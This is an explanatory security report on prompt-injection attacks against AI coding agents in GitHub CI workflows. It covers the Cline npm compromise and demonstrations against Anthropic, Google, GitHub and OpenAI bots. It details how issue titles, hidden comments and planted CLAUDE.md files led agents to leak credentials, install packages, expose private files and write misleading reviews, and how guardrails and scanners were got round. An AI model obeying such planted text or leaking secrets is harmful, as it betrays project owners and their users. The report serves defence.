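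Attackers can also use credentials stolen in one attack to carry out the next, even where the workflows have no flaw. In November 2026, attackers used 4,837 compromised GitHub accounts to open pull requests across 61,764 repositories, according to TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack*. Zorz (2026), in *Check your GitHub repos*, reports that their program for stealing secrets ran in more than 1,800 of them. GitHub's limits on pull requests from forks do not help when the attacker is using the account of someone with write access. HEAL Security reports that an attacker got into Nx's repository with a contributor's access token, stolen in an earlier attack on other software, and then published a malicious version of Nx's editor extension.

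## What changes when the text goes to a language model instead of a shell?

An attacker exploiting a shell script has to write something the shell can run, such as a quotation mark followed by a command. A language model, however, may treat an ordinary sentence as an instruction. According to Wang and colleagues, an attack on a model-driven workflow needs only influence over meaning, whereas script injection needs control over syntax.

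Researchers have published three routes by which outside text can cause harm through a model:

- Prompt-to-agent: the text reaches an agent's prompt and steers the agent's own tools.
- Prompt-to-script: the text influences a model's answer, and a later workflow step acts on that answer.
- Instruction file: a pull request brings its own version of a file such as `CLAUDE.md`, which the agent loads as guidance from the project's owners.

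Wang and colleagues introduced the terms prompt-to-agent and prompt-to-script in May 2026. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) studied instruction files by running real workflows in temporary GitHub repositories.

### OpenAI's labelling bot

According to Wang and colleagues, the triage bot in OpenAI's Codex repository has both a prompt-to-agent and a prompt-to-script flaw. One of the bot's jobs asks an agent for labels, and a second job attaches them. In a copy of the workflow from April 2026, OpenAI's *Issue Labeler*, the prompt describes 24 labels, and only the second job has permission to edit issues.

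The prompt-to-agent flaw is in the first job, which puts the issue's title and body in the prompt. If Codex follows a request in the issue's body, it can use any tool the job gives it. OpenAI limited the damage by giving this job a token that can only read the repository, but the job still needs an OpenAI key. OpenAI's *Security* guide for the Codex action warns that if anyone can start the bot, strangers may use it to get free work at the owner's expense. It also warns that even an agent that can only read files could find the key if it had administrator rights on the runner. According to OpenAI's *Codex GitHub Action*, the action removes those rights by default before it starts the agent.

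The prompt-to-script flaw is in the second job. It never reads the issue, but it acts on the first job's output, which the issue may have influenced. Its script receives that output in an environment variable, checks that it contains a list, and passes each label to GitHub's command-line program as a separate argument. A label containing a quotation mark or a semicolon therefore can't run a command.

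But the script doesn't compare the labels with the 24 in the prompt. The required format only restricts each label to text, so someone who steers the model could make it choose a label outside that list. The harm would be small, because the second job takes the issue number from GitHub's event record and can label only the issue that started the run. OpenAI acknowledged the flaw when Wang and colleagues reported it.

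Google's example workflow for its Gemini action checked the labels but let the model's answer determine which issues received them. A malicious issue could therefore change the labels on an unrelated issue or pull request. Google fixed the example after Wang and colleagues reported the flaw.

A model's answer can also reintroduce ordinary script injection. GitHub offered a template workflow that asked a model to summarise each new issue. The model had no tools, but the next step pasted its summary between single quotation marks in a shell script. Even a harmless "doesn't" in the summary would have broken the script, because the shell reads an apostrophe as the end of the string. An attacker who influenced the wording could have made the text after an apostrophe run as a command, in a job whose token could edit issues.

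The template already put the summary in an environment variable, but the script didn't use that variable. GitHub corrected this in late February 2026, though Wang and colleagues found 93 workflows that still used the old version. In the corrected version, text in the summary can't run as a command. Whoever opened the issue can still influence what the summary says, and the workflow posts it as a comment on the project's behalf.

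Microsoft (2026) describes the same pattern in tools from different vendors: a workflow puts outside text into a prompt and then acts on the model's output.

### Instructions that arrive with the code

Anthropic's action prompts the model to "always read and follow" `CLAUDE.md`. If that file comes from the pull request, an outside contributor can instruct the model that reviews their changes.

In one of Isbarov and colleagues' tests, a pull request added a web security module with a subtle flaw. The time it took to compare secret tokens varied slightly with the input, which can help an attacker guess a token. Claude reported the flaw when the pull request contained no instruction file. When the pull request included a `CLAUDE.md` that put such comparisons outside the scope of the review, Claude wrote that the code handled them appropriately. This attack needed no shell command or stolen credential.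 In other tests, instruction files made agents reveal credentials in their review comments.

For most of the models, at least one attack worked when the instructions were in an instruction file but failed when the same instructions were in the pull request's description.

GitHub Security Lab's standard advice against pwn requests is to use the `pull_request` trigger, which gives only partial protection here. The agent still loads the file, and a misleading review requires neither secrets nor write access. The trigger does stop bots that need a provider's key from reviewing pull requests from forks.

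The table compares the three routes with the two older flaws. In every row, the text or files come from an outsider.

| Flaw | What the outsider supplies | What interprets it | Whose authority it uses | How results get out | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script injection | A title, comment, branch name or similar text | The shell | The job's, including its token and secrets | Through any command the runner can execute | Passing the text in an environment variable |
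| Pwn request | Code or build files in a pull request | Build and test programs | The job's, including its token and secrets | Through any command the runner can execute | Never running the code in a privileged job |
| Prompt-to-agent | Text in an issue, pull request or comment | The model | The agent's, including its tools and any credentials it can reach | Through the agent's tools, for example in a comment | Keeping outsiders' text away from the agent; limits on its tools only reduce the harm |
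| Prompt-to-script | Text in an issue, pull request or comment | The model, then a later script | The later job's, including its token | Through whatever the later job does, such as labelling | An environment variable to protect the script, and a check on every value in the answer |
| Instruction file | A file such as `CLAUDE.md` in a pull request | The agent's software, which loads it, then the model | The project owners', along with the agent's tools | Through the agent's tools or a misleading review | Loading the owners' version of the file |

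### Why quoting has no equivalent in a prompt

A shell has a grammar, fixed rules that determine which characters start a command and which belong to a value. An environment variable works as a defence because it keeps the value out of the text that the shell parses.

Databases offer a similar protection. In SQL injection, text that someone enters on a website runs as part of a database command. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the value separately so that the database never interprets the value as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025) argues that language models have nothing comparable. A model receives the developer's instructions and the outsider's text as a single sequence of tokens, which are small pieces of text, and predicts the next token.

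An environment variable therefore protects a script but not a prompt. Google's Gemini example put the issue text in a variable and then inserted its contents into the prompt. This kept the text from running as a shell command, but the model still read the same words.

The same applies to another older remedy, passing the text to an action as a setting. This still prevents script injection, as Lobacevski explained in 2021. But an action that runs a model has a `prompt` setting, and text that maintainers put there goes straight to the model.

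Maintainers can mark where the outside text begins. In OpenAI's example of a review bot, a line of dashes separates the maintainers' instructions from the pull request's title and body. The model may or may not take that line into account, whereas a shell always applies the exact meaning of a quotation mark. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls separators, role labels and written warnings useful but says they "do not create a hard security boundary". Wang and colleagues likewise do not count an instruction to ignore injection attempts as a defence, because the model reads the warning and the attack as part of the same text.

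Filtering is also harder, because a shell has a limited number of special characters but a request can be phrased in any number of ways. OpenAI advises maintainers to sanitise text before putting it in a prompt and to look for hidden HTML comments. Removing those comments makes sense, but David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases. Isbarov and colleagues had a model reword two successful instruction files in ten ways each, and all 20 versions worked. They ran this check with only one workflow and one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it suggests that blocking the exact wording of a known attack would achieve little.

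Maintainers can still use strict rules for data with a narrow format. An issue number can't contain an instruction, and a script can compare a model's answer with a list of permitted labels. Wang and colleagues suggest giving the agent only the issue number and letting it fetch the issue's text through a restricted command. This keeps the stranger's text out of the maintainers' instructions, though the model still reads that text.

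### What counts as passive data for a model?

GitHub Security Lab gives examples of treating a stranger's files as passive data, such as searching them or comparing them with the project's version. These examples depend on programs that don't act on the meaning of the text. A compiler skips comments, and a search program only looks for matching characters.

A model that reviews the same files may follow an instruction in a comment, a paragraph of documentation, the name of a test or an error message. The lab considered it safe for a privileged workflow to list the differences between a pull request and the main branch. If the maintainers add a step in which an agent summarises those differences, they create a prompt-to-agent flaw, even though the workflow still runs none of the stranger's code.

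If a review bot followed the lab's principle, the pull request couldn't influence the review, and the bot would be useless. The principle still works for ordinary programs, but maintainers can't meet it for a model by passing the input as text instead of code. They can only limit what happens when the text influences the model in a way they didn't intend.

### Can training create the missing boundary?

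David C thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection, and prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who has fewer. Developers can usually fix such a program. If a model will always be open to this kind of trick, developers should instead limit what it can do, with safeguards that don't depend on the model.

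David C quotes a rule from a discussion between developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. OpenAI's labelling bot partly follows this rule. The agent that reads a stranger's issue can't change the repository, but a second job uses the agent's answer to attach labels, which the stranger could not do directly.

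Other researchers have tried to teach models the distinction, and *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) summarises several of their methods. StruQ uses ordinary software to put instructions and data into separate channels, and trains the model to follow only instructions from the instruction channel. An instruction hierarchy trains the model to give priority to more privileged sources, so that a developer's instructions outrank text from a web page or an issue. SecAlign trains the model to prefer responses that carry out the authorised task over those that follow an injected instruction.

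Recent models appear to resist prompt injection better. In Isbarov and colleagues' tests, all three Claude models, the two newer GPT models and the newest Gemini model withstood every attempt to extract data or manipulate a review through the text of an issue or pull request. The tests can't show how much of this resistance came from training rather than from the instructions that the vendors' software adds. Researchers are still working on the problem. *IH-Challenge* (2026) provides a dataset for training leading models to follow instruction hierarchies, and *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) examines how these hierarchies fail in reasoning models.

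*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that prompt injection cannot be perfectly prevented in a model that represents instructions and data in the same mathematical space with no enforced separation between them. This rules out a guarantee for such models, but not a low failure rate. The paper compares them to ordinary computers, which keep programs and data in the same memory. No single protection made that safe, so engineers had to combine changes to hardware, operating systems and programming languages.

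David C accepts that training and marking can make attacks harder, so the disagreement is mostly about how much a developer should rely on them. In a CI pipeline, an attacker can try many times with almost no effort, as hackerbot-claw did against awesome-go. A model that rarely follows injected instructions may be good enough to choose labels, but it would be a poor safeguard for a token that can publish software, because one successful attack could compromise the project's users.

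### How an instruction file resembles a pwn request

A malicious `CLAUDE.md` is more like a malicious Makefile than like script injection. In script injection, maintainers mistakenly mix outside text into their own script. `CLAUDE.md` is a complete file that the agent is supposed to follow, just as `make` is supposed to follow a Makefile, and the mistake with either file is letting a stranger supply it. Quoting doesn't help, and the remedy is to use the project's own copy.

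Anthropic made this change after a flaw in its action. A settings file called `.mcp.json` lists helper programs that give Claude Code additional tools. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-47751*, versions of the action before 1.0.74 read this file from the pull request and enabled every program on the list. A stranger could therefore run code on the runner and steal the workflow's secrets, even if a trusted maintainer had started the review. This was close to an ordinary pwn request, because the harmful code came from the pull request's settings rather than the model's actions. Version 1.0.74 restores `.mcp.json` and the `.claude` folder from the target branch before Claude Code starts.

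Anthropic also recommends keeping the project's own branch in the main working folder and putting the stranger's files in a subfolder. The agent can then read the proposed changes while taking its settings from the maintainers' files. Anthropic's lower-level `claude-code-base-action` doesn't restore the settings, so maintainers who use it have to arrange this themselves.

In both cases, maintainers also can't easily list every dangerous file. GitHub Security Lab made this point about build systems, which can run code from many places. Agents also keep gaining new kinds of settings files. Isbarov and colleagues note that Gemini's command-line tool can load custom commands from a repository, and that Anthropic's action supports custom tools written in Python or TypeScript. They didn't test these in attacks, but a filter that removes only Markdown files, such as `CLAUDE.md`, would miss them.

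Unlike a shell, a language model may refuse the instructions it receives. `make` runs the commands in a Makefile every time, whereas Claude Code refused to follow both of hackerbot-claw's instruction files. But an instruction hierarchy may offer little help, since the agent's software has already presented the stranger's file as coming from a privileged source. Isbarov and colleagues argue that the model then can't tell the file from one the owners wrote. Some newer models in their tests refused to follow such files anyway, perhaps because the instructions looked suspicious.

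Removing privileges also helps less than it does against a pwn request. Projects routinely run strangers' code in jobs with no secrets and a read-only token, where a malicious Makefile can do little to the project. A malicious instruction file in such a job can still make an AI reviewer overlook a security flaw. When Isbarov and colleagues stopped the agent from merging pull requests, it still produced misleading reviews, and a maintainer who trusted one might have merged the flawed code by hand.

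Loading the owners' version of `CLAUDE.md` doesn't remove all of the stranger's text either. Never running code from a pull request in a privileged job prevents the pwn request, but when an agent ignores the stranger's `CLAUDE.md`, the stranger can still put the same request in a code comment or the pull request's description. The request no longer has the owners' authority, and the model is more likely to refuse it, but the agent still has to read it to do the review.

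## What happened to the Cline coding tool in February 2026?

Cline is an open-source AI coding assistant that most people use as a code editor extension. Its makers have announced five million installs. They also publish a command-line version on npm. On February 17, 2026, an unknown person published a version of the command-line tool that installed a second AI agent, OpenClaw, on users' machines. The attack probably began three weeks earlier with the title of a GitHub issue.

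### A triage bot with a shell

On December 21, 2025, Cline's maintainers added a workflow that started whenever someone opened an issue. It ran Anthropic's `claude-code-action` with Claude Opus 4.5 and asked Claude to act as a first responder. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) reproduces the workflow's settings. Any GitHub user could start the workflow, which inserted the issue's title into the prompt. Claude could read and write files, search the web and run any shell command on the runner.

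The maintainers had limited the job's access by restricting the workflow token and directly exposing only one secret, the key for Anthropic's service. With these credentials, someone who took over the job could run up Cline's bill with Anthropic but could not publish a release or delete entries from the build cache. Like the faulty workflows at Nx and Angular, this one looked fairly safe to anyone who considered only the credentials it held.

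### From an issue title to the release credentials

Khan found the flaw in late December and worked out how an outsider could use a GitHub issue to reach Cline's releases. In his tests, the issue title contained an instruction for Claude to install a software package before continuing with the triage. The package came from a stranger's fork, but its address appeared to belong to Cline. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) explains that this is because GitHub makes commits in a fork available through the original repository's address.

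The package contained an installation script that ran as soon as Claude started the installation, so Claude had no chance to inspect it. Khan tried this on a copy of the repository, using his own Anthropic key, and Claude installed the package every time. He reproduced only this first step, and worked out the rest from Cline's workflow files and a technique he had already used against other projects.

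After that, the attack no longer needed the model. The stranger's code could poison the build cache with the method Khan had used at Angular, even if the triage workflow did not use caching. According to Khan, any workflow running on the default branch could write entries to the shared cache under names it chose. Willison (2026) attributes the problem to a cache key that the triage and release workflows shared, but by Khan's account, separate keys would not have helped.

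Cline published a test version every night at about 2 a.m. UTC. To save time, the nightly workflow restored its JavaScript libraries from the cache, so it would have loaded the attacker's files. The workflow also held credentials for npm and for two extension marketplaces, Microsoft's VS Code Marketplace and Open VSX.

The nightly credentials could also be used to publish production releases. The marketplaces tie a credential to a publisher, and Cline used the same publisher for its nightly and production extensions. The npm token was tied to a package, and Cline used the same package for nightly and production releases of its command-line tool. Cline's production workflow did not restore files from the cache, and its production releases needed a maintainer's approval. Neither precaution would stop someone who had stolen the nightly credentials, because they could publish without running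 Cline's workflow.

GitHub's June 2026 cache restrictions appear to block this route by default, because anyone can open an issue and the triage workflow ran on the default branch.

### Thirty-nine days without a fix

Khan reported the flaw on January 1, 2026, through GitHub's private reporting system and by email. He emailed again on January 8 and messaged Cline's chief executive on January 18, but received no reply to either message. He sent a last email on February 7 and received only a ticket number. He published his findings on February 9, and Cline removed the triage workflow about half an hour later.

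Meanwhile, someone had tried the attack on Cline's real repository. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, used an archive of public GitHub activity to recover a deleted issue from January 28. An account called `glthub-actions`, with an "l" where "github" has an "i", had opened the issue and used its title to tell Claude to install a package from the account's own fork. The account closed the issue about five minutes later and changed the title to "user error".

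Khan had tested the attack in a public copy of Cline's repository, where anyone could read his test issues. Bargury thinks the attacker found the method there. The same account had also attacked one of the software company New Relic's test repositories the day before, by putting a shell command in a branch name. This attacker, at least, used script injection and prompt injection interchangeably to attack CI pipelines.

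### Eight hours on npm

Cline began replacing its credentials on February 9. The next day, someone wrote anonymously to Khan, claiming to have npm and Open VSX credentials for Cline that still worked. Khan passed this on. On February 11, Cline told him that it had replaced all its publishing credentials and revoked the old ones. It had also checked every release since December 21 and found no unauthorised ones.

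At 3:26 a.m. Pacific Time on February 17, someone used an old npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. According to Cline's security advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), the main program was identical to the one in version 2.2.3. The attacker had changed only the package's settings file, adding an instruction for npm to also install OpenClaw. The release did not affect Cline's editor extensions.

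*Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports that StepSecurity's monitoring system flagged the release 14 minutes after it appeared. The release had no provenance and came from a user account instead of Cline's pipeline. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 a.m. and marked the bad one as deprecated at 11:30, about eight hours after its release.

OpenClaw is a legitimate open-source agent that can run commands and read files on its owner's computer. Likhith warned that OpenClaw's background service could give an attacker lasting access to the computer. But Plate (2026), a researcher at the security company Endor Labs, found in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* that the release neither installed nor started that service. Plate judged the impact low and thought the attack was more like a prank. The attacker could have used the same install script to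 steal credentials from everyone who installed the update.

### Were there 4,000 compromised machines?

Likhith counted about 4,000 downloads of the bad version. grith's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) presented this figure as a number of machines. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), a short item about grith's article, presented it as a number of installations. Krebs on Security (2026) referred to thousands of systems with a rogue copy of OpenClaw.

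A download count can't show how many people were affected. CI runners often download a package again for each job, and security scanners and mirrors download packages without installing them. Plate reports 418,545 downloads for the 30 days ending February 17, an average of about 4,650 every eight hours. The figure of 4,000 therefore looks like Cline's usual traffic, including any automated downloads.

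Microsoft's threat intelligence team saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, according to The Hacker News (2026), which is some separate evidence that the script reached real machines. Microsoft's description does not include a number, so how many machines were affected remains unknown.

### Why did the old token still work?

Creating a new token does not cancel the old one, which has to be revoked separately. Cline tried to revoke the old token on February 9 but deleted the wrong one. It explained the mistake to Khan on February 17 and admitted it should have looked into his warning more carefully instead of assuming the replacement was complete.

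npm also still accepted tokens for the package. Plate concluded from the package's public records that Cline had turned on trusted publishing without blocking token-based releases, which maintainers have to do separately.

The accounts conflict on when Cline adopted trusted publishing. Likhith reports that all its earlier legitimate releases used it, whereas grith claims that Cline was not using provenance at the time. The records Plate reproduces include a nightly version published through the trusted workflow, with a February 17 timestamp in its version number. Cline was therefore using trusted publishing for at least some releases that day, several hours before it withdrew the bad version. Even after a project switches to trusted publishing, a stolen token can still publish until maintainers revoke it or block token-based releases, which weakens grith's argument that the switch alone would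 have prevented the attack.

### Did the issue title lead to the release?

Cline's advisory confirms that the attacker used a stolen npm token but does not explain how the attacker got it. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* describes Khan's chain and adds that nobody has publicly confirmed exactly how the token was stolen. The evidence for Khan's chain is circumstantial but fairly strong.

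Khan showed that the first step worked on a copy of the repository. He also found signs that someone had poisoned Cline's real cache. Between January 31 and February 3, several nightly runs failed during a clean-up step that almost never fails, and they left no output. His public cache-poisoning tool can cause this kind of failure. One of the affected workflows published to npm. Khan considered the triage bot the most obvious way in but wrote that the attacker's starting point was unclear.

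Bargury's archive search also found an attempted prompt injection three days before the first of these failures. Bargury attributes the whole attack, including the npm release, to the `glthub-actions` account with high confidence. But the archive records public events, such as new issues and forks, and cannot show what Claude did on the runner or who later had the token. Different people may have opened the issue, written to Khan and published the release.

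Khan writes that the person behind the release "presumably" exploited the same flaw, but some later articles present the theft as settled. For example, grith cites Khan for its claim that the attacker stole all three credentials through the nightly workflow.

The order of events closely matches Khan's attack chain, and none of these investigators proposes another explanation. The biggest gap in the evidence is between the poisoned cache and the stolen token. A log showing the token being sent out during a nightly run would fill most of that gap.

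### One new link

Khan and Snyk both point out that the attack combined known techniques. Aikido Security had already described the same kind of misconfigured AI workflow in its PromptPwnd research. Only the first step is new compared with older attacks on CI pipelines. The table pairs each step with an earlier case, assuming the attacker followed Khan's route.

| Link in the chain | What made it possible | Earlier case |
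|---|---|---|
| Issue title to shell command | An agent with a shell read text from anyone | Angular, where a branch name ran as a command without a model |
| Triage job to shared cache | Any run on the default branch could write to the cache | Angular |
| Cache to nightly release | A workflow with publishing credentials restored cached files | Angular, where the workflow held a bot's token |
| Nightly to production credentials | The same credentials could publish both kinds of release | Nx, where one npm token could publish several packages |
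| Stolen token to npm release | The token was still valid, and npm still accepted it | Nx |

Maintainers could have broken the chain at any of these steps. Khan recommended three fixes, only the first of which would have involved the model: removing the triage agent's shell access and its ability to change files, no longer using the cache in release workflows, and publishing nightly versions under a separate name with separate credentials.

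### What Cline changed

On February 9, Cline removed its issue and pull request bots and stopped using the cache in workflows that handle publishing credentials. After the unauthorised release, it revoked the correct token and moved its npm releases to trusted publishing. According to grith's summary of Cline's post-mortem, it also added checks for replacing credentials, commissioned outside security audits and began work on a formal process for handling vulnerability reports.

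Cline also publishes sample workflows for users to run its agent in their own projects. In an older version of the sample for answering issue comments, the job had permission to write to issues. The current version has three jobs. The first checks that the commenter can write to the repository, the second runs the agent with a read-only token, and the third posts the answer. Cline warns that text in an issue could still steer the agent, which can run any shell command, read the model provider's key and connect to the internet.

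A similar sample for reviewing pull requests skips those from forks, where the provider's key is unavailable. Maintainers can read a fork's pull request and then start the review by hand. Cline warns that a run started this way can still write to caches that other workflows restore.

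## What else has been shown against AI bots in CI?

The attack on Cline probably began when a stranger's text reached a triage bot. Between December 2025 and November 2026, researchers used the same entry point to attack bots that Anthropic, Google, GitHub and OpenAI built or operated. Most of the tests ran on copies or in the researchers' own repositories, but a few reached the vendors' real systems.

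### PromptPwnd: one detailed test and a longer list of suspects

In December 2025, the security company Aikido coined the name PromptPwnd for workflows that pass outside text to an agent with privileged tools. The main example in Daelman's *PromptPwnd* is the triage workflow in the repository of Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent.

The workflow put each issue's title and body into the agent's prompt. The agent could view, edit and comment on issues. The job also held a Gemini key, a Google Cloud access token, and a workflow token that could change issues and pull requests. Aikido submitted an issue that looked like an ordinary bug report but also contained instructions, and the agent copied the Gemini key and the workflow token into the issue's text. In a public repository, anyone could have read them.

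Aikido ran this test in a private copy of the repository with test credentials, so no real Google credentials leaked. The test did not cover the cloud token, but Daelman thinks the same approach would have worked for it. Google has since fixed the workflow.

If an agent can read credentials, it can leak them through any text it can publish. Even permission to edit issues, which sounds modest and is useful to a triage bot, gives it a way to do so.

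Aikido also claims that the flaw affected at least five Fortune 500 companies, but it didn't name them or describe their workflows. Daelman acknowledges that only some of the workflows Aikido found had confirmed exploit paths, and that in some cases the attacker would need to be a collaborator. The workflows without confirmed paths were included because they put outside text in a prompt and gave the agent powerful tools or credentials. The figure may therefore include companies where Aikido saw a risky configuration but never carried out an attack.

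The evidence on other products is also mixed. In Aikido's tests of Anthropic's action, an attacker could almost always get a privileged token if the workflow let any GitHub user start it, even when Claude fetched the issue's text itself. Daelman infers from the settings of OpenAI's action that an attack would work only if maintainers both opened the workflow to everyone and turned off a default protection on the runner.

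### Comment and Control: three agents from three vendors

In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan published attacks on three agents, with help from Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. In the post, reproduced in ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft Claude Code Gemini Cli* (2026), Guan explains that the name "Comment and Control" is a play on "command and control", the channel an attacker uses to direct hijacked machines. These attacks used GitHub as that channel, both to send instructions to the agents and to retrieve the stolen credentials.

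| Agent | What the outsider controlled | What the agent could reach | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review, which checks pull requests | The pull request's title | A shell, an Anthropic key and the workflow token | Both credentials appeared in a comment, presented as a security finding |
| Gemini CLI Action, used on issues | An issue's title and comments | A Gemini key | The key appeared in a public comment |
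| GitHub Copilot Agent, which writes code to resolve issues | A hidden HTML comment in an issue | A shell and four credentials | Copilot put the credentials in a file and opened a pull request containing it |

Copilot had the most protection. GitHub removed sensitive values from the environment of the agent's shell, scanned its changes for known credential formats, and used a firewall to block connections to most external sites. But the shell could still read the credentials from other processes on the same machine, and the scanner didn't recognise them in encoded form. The firewall had to allow traffic to GitHub, and the attack didn't need to reach any other site.

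The Copilot attack also required a person to assign the issue to the agent, and that person would have seen only the harmless part of the text. The other two agents could start automatically. But as Guan acknowledges, a pull request from a fork normally gets no secrets, so an outsider could use the first attack only where maintainers had given such runs access to secrets, for example by choosing a privileged trigger.

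All three vendors confirmed the findings, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. Anthropic said its review action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection" and blocked the one command Guan's demonstration used. Guan told SecurityWeek that a reworded attack should still work in principle, but had not tried a full bypass of the fix. Google added warnings to its agent's instructions but left the agent's tools unchanged. GitHub called the exposure a known limitation of its design.

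### The caller check that trusted every bot

By default, Anthropic's general-purpose `claude-code-action` refuses to run for anyone without write access to the repository. In January 2026, a researcher at the security company GMO Flatt Security found a way past this check. *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026), published that June, gives the details.

The gate let through any account whose name ended in `[bot]`, without checking its permissions. These accounts belong to GitHub Apps, programs that act on GitHub under their own identity. Anyone can create an app, install it in their own repository, and use it to open an issue in any public repository. Trusting apps had seemed reasonable because administrators choose which ones to install, but an app can open issues even in public repositories that have never installed it.

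A second check, which required the caller to be human, would have stopped this. The action performed that check when it responded to `@claude` mentions, but not when it ran with a fixed prompt from the maintainers.

RyotaK demonstrated the consequences with the triage workflow from Anthropic's Claude Code repository. Claude used a tool to fetch the issue's description, which an outsider could write. Claude could also read files on the runner and update issues, and RyotaK got it to copy the job's environment variables into the issue. These included credentials that the job used to prove its identity to outside services. An attacker could exchange them through Anthropic's server for a stronger token that could change the repository's code and workflow files.

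The action's own repository ran a similar workflow, so RyotaK warned that an attacker could have changed the action and compromised every project that used it. The report includes a test commit made through the flaw, but the spread to other projects is hypothetical. Projects that specified an exact commit of the action would not have picked up the change automatically.

Anthropic fixed the gate by adding the human check where it was missing. The discussion of that change, *fix: add checkHumanActor to agent mode*, links to a project that tests Linux kernel patches. The project's AI reviews stopped working after the fix because they had relied on the flaw without anyone knowing. The maintainers had never listed their bot as an allowed caller, and the action had not required it before the fix.

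The fix did nothing for workflows that let everyone in on purpose. Anthropic's sample triage workflow did this, and many projects had copied it. RyotaK described how a stranger could use such a workflow to reach a better protected one in the same repository:

1. The stranger opens an issue that makes the triage agent reveal its workflow token in the run's public summary. The token can edit issues.
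2. The stranger waits for a maintainer to open an issue that mentions `@claude`.
3. The stranger uses the token to edit that issue before the second agent reads it.
4. The second agent runs on the maintainer's authority but reads the stranger's text.

Anthropic turned off the public summaries by default and made the action ignore text edited after the trigger. The attack resembles the "safe to test" race in ordinary workflows.

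In August 2026, CodeAnt AI's *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* described another form of the race in version 1.0.185 of the action, which checked both the caller's permissions and the time of each comment. A collaborator who could manage issues but not change code still couldn't start the agent. But CodeAnt AI found that once a maintainer had started it by adding a label, the collaborator could influence what the agent read during a run that could edit, commit and push code. Because the attacker must already be a collaborator, the finding matters less for protection against strangers.

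### What Microsoft saw in public repositories

Microsoft began its June 2026 research after seeing people attempt prompt injection in public repositories that used agents from several vendors. In one case, someone hid instructions in an HTML comment in an issue, as in Guan's Copilot test.

In another case, an issue disguised as a request for a diagnostic feature went to a bot that could search a documentation project's files, read them and open pull requests. The bot found the page named in the issue, added an invisible image tag, and prepared the change for a pull request. If someone had merged it, the published page could have run code in visitors' browsers and stolen their login sessions.

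The repository was a fork of a major project, and Microsoft believes the person was using it to test which instructions worked before disclosing or exploiting them. The person may have been a researcher or an attacker. The bot followed the instructions, but Microsoft doesn't report any harm to the original project or its readers.

Microsoft then ran its own lab test of Anthropic's action, using a workflow that any GitHub user could start. Anthropic had isolated Claude's shell and removed credentials from the shell's environment. But Claude's file-reading tool ran outside this isolation and could still read the main process's environment, including the Anthropic key. Text that an outsider could put in an issue made Claude read the key and output it in an altered form that GitHub's scanner missed. Anthropic responded by blocking access to the files involved.

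### GitLost: private files in a public reply

With GitHub Agentic Workflows, maintainers describe a task in ordinary language, and GitHub's software turns the description into a workflow with an agent. In July 2026, the company Noma Security showed how one of these workflows could leak private files. In *GitLost*, Levi describes a workflow that started when someone assigned an issue. It read the issue's title and body and posted a reply. The agent could read other repositories in the same organisation, including private ones.

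The researchers wrote an issue that looked like a request from a sales executive after a customer meeting. An automated process assigned it. The agent then fetched the README files of a public and a private repository and posted their contents in a public comment.

The earlier demonstrations involved stealing a credential, but in this one the attacker wanted the private text itself. The agent was allowed to read that text and to reply to the issue. Each permission looks reasonable alone, but anyone could read the reply, so together they gave an attacker outside the organisation access to files that only its members should have seen. The agent didn't have to run a command or change any code.

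A read-only token is a strong restriction in a public repository, because the code is public anyway. It protects much less when the agent can also read private repositories. An organisation has to grant that access separately, so GitLost threatened only those that had done so.

GitHub had guardrails meant to prevent such a leak. The researchers tried different wordings until the agent complied, so the guardrails stopped some versions of the request, but an attacker can also keep trying. Noma calls the attacker "unauthenticated", though opening an issue requires a GitHub account. The attacker didn't need any access to the organisation.

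Noma used its own repositories for the test and linked to the public record of the run. In September, Cross (2026) reported in *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues* that nobody had confirmed an attack in the wild.

### August 2026: the vendors' own workflows

At the Black Hat security conference in August, Elad Meged of Novee Security presented attacks on the workflows that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI used in their own repositories. The vendors shipped similar defaults to customers, so other organisations could have been exposed in the same way, according to eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents*. An attendee's notes, *Elad Meged (Novee Security)*, describe what happened at each vendor.

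Meged attacked Anthropic's Claude Code repository through an issue that mentioned `@claude`. The agent could edit files and run some Git commands, and Anthropic had written 23 checks to keep those commands from running anything else. One permitted Git command had an option that could start another program, which gave the attacker access to the workflow token, the Anthropic key and the job's other secrets.

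Anthropic removed that route, and Meged found two more over about three months. The second route used a file-reading command that Anthropic had left off a list of restrictions. The third used a web tool that could visit about 98 pre-approved sites, and leaked the secret through public download counts on one of them. SecurityBrief US quotes Anthropic's assessment that the exposure could affect "the runner's repository token and any workflow-injected secrets".

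The target at Google was again Gemini CLI's triage workflow, which ran on every new issue. Google had removed credentials from the environment of the process that ran the agent's commands, but that process could still read them from its parent process. A list of allowed commands should have prevented this, but Google's software didn't enforce it while the agent was running. Meged said an outsider could gain write access to the repository by opening a single issue. Google responded by redesigning how Gemini CLI decides what to trust.

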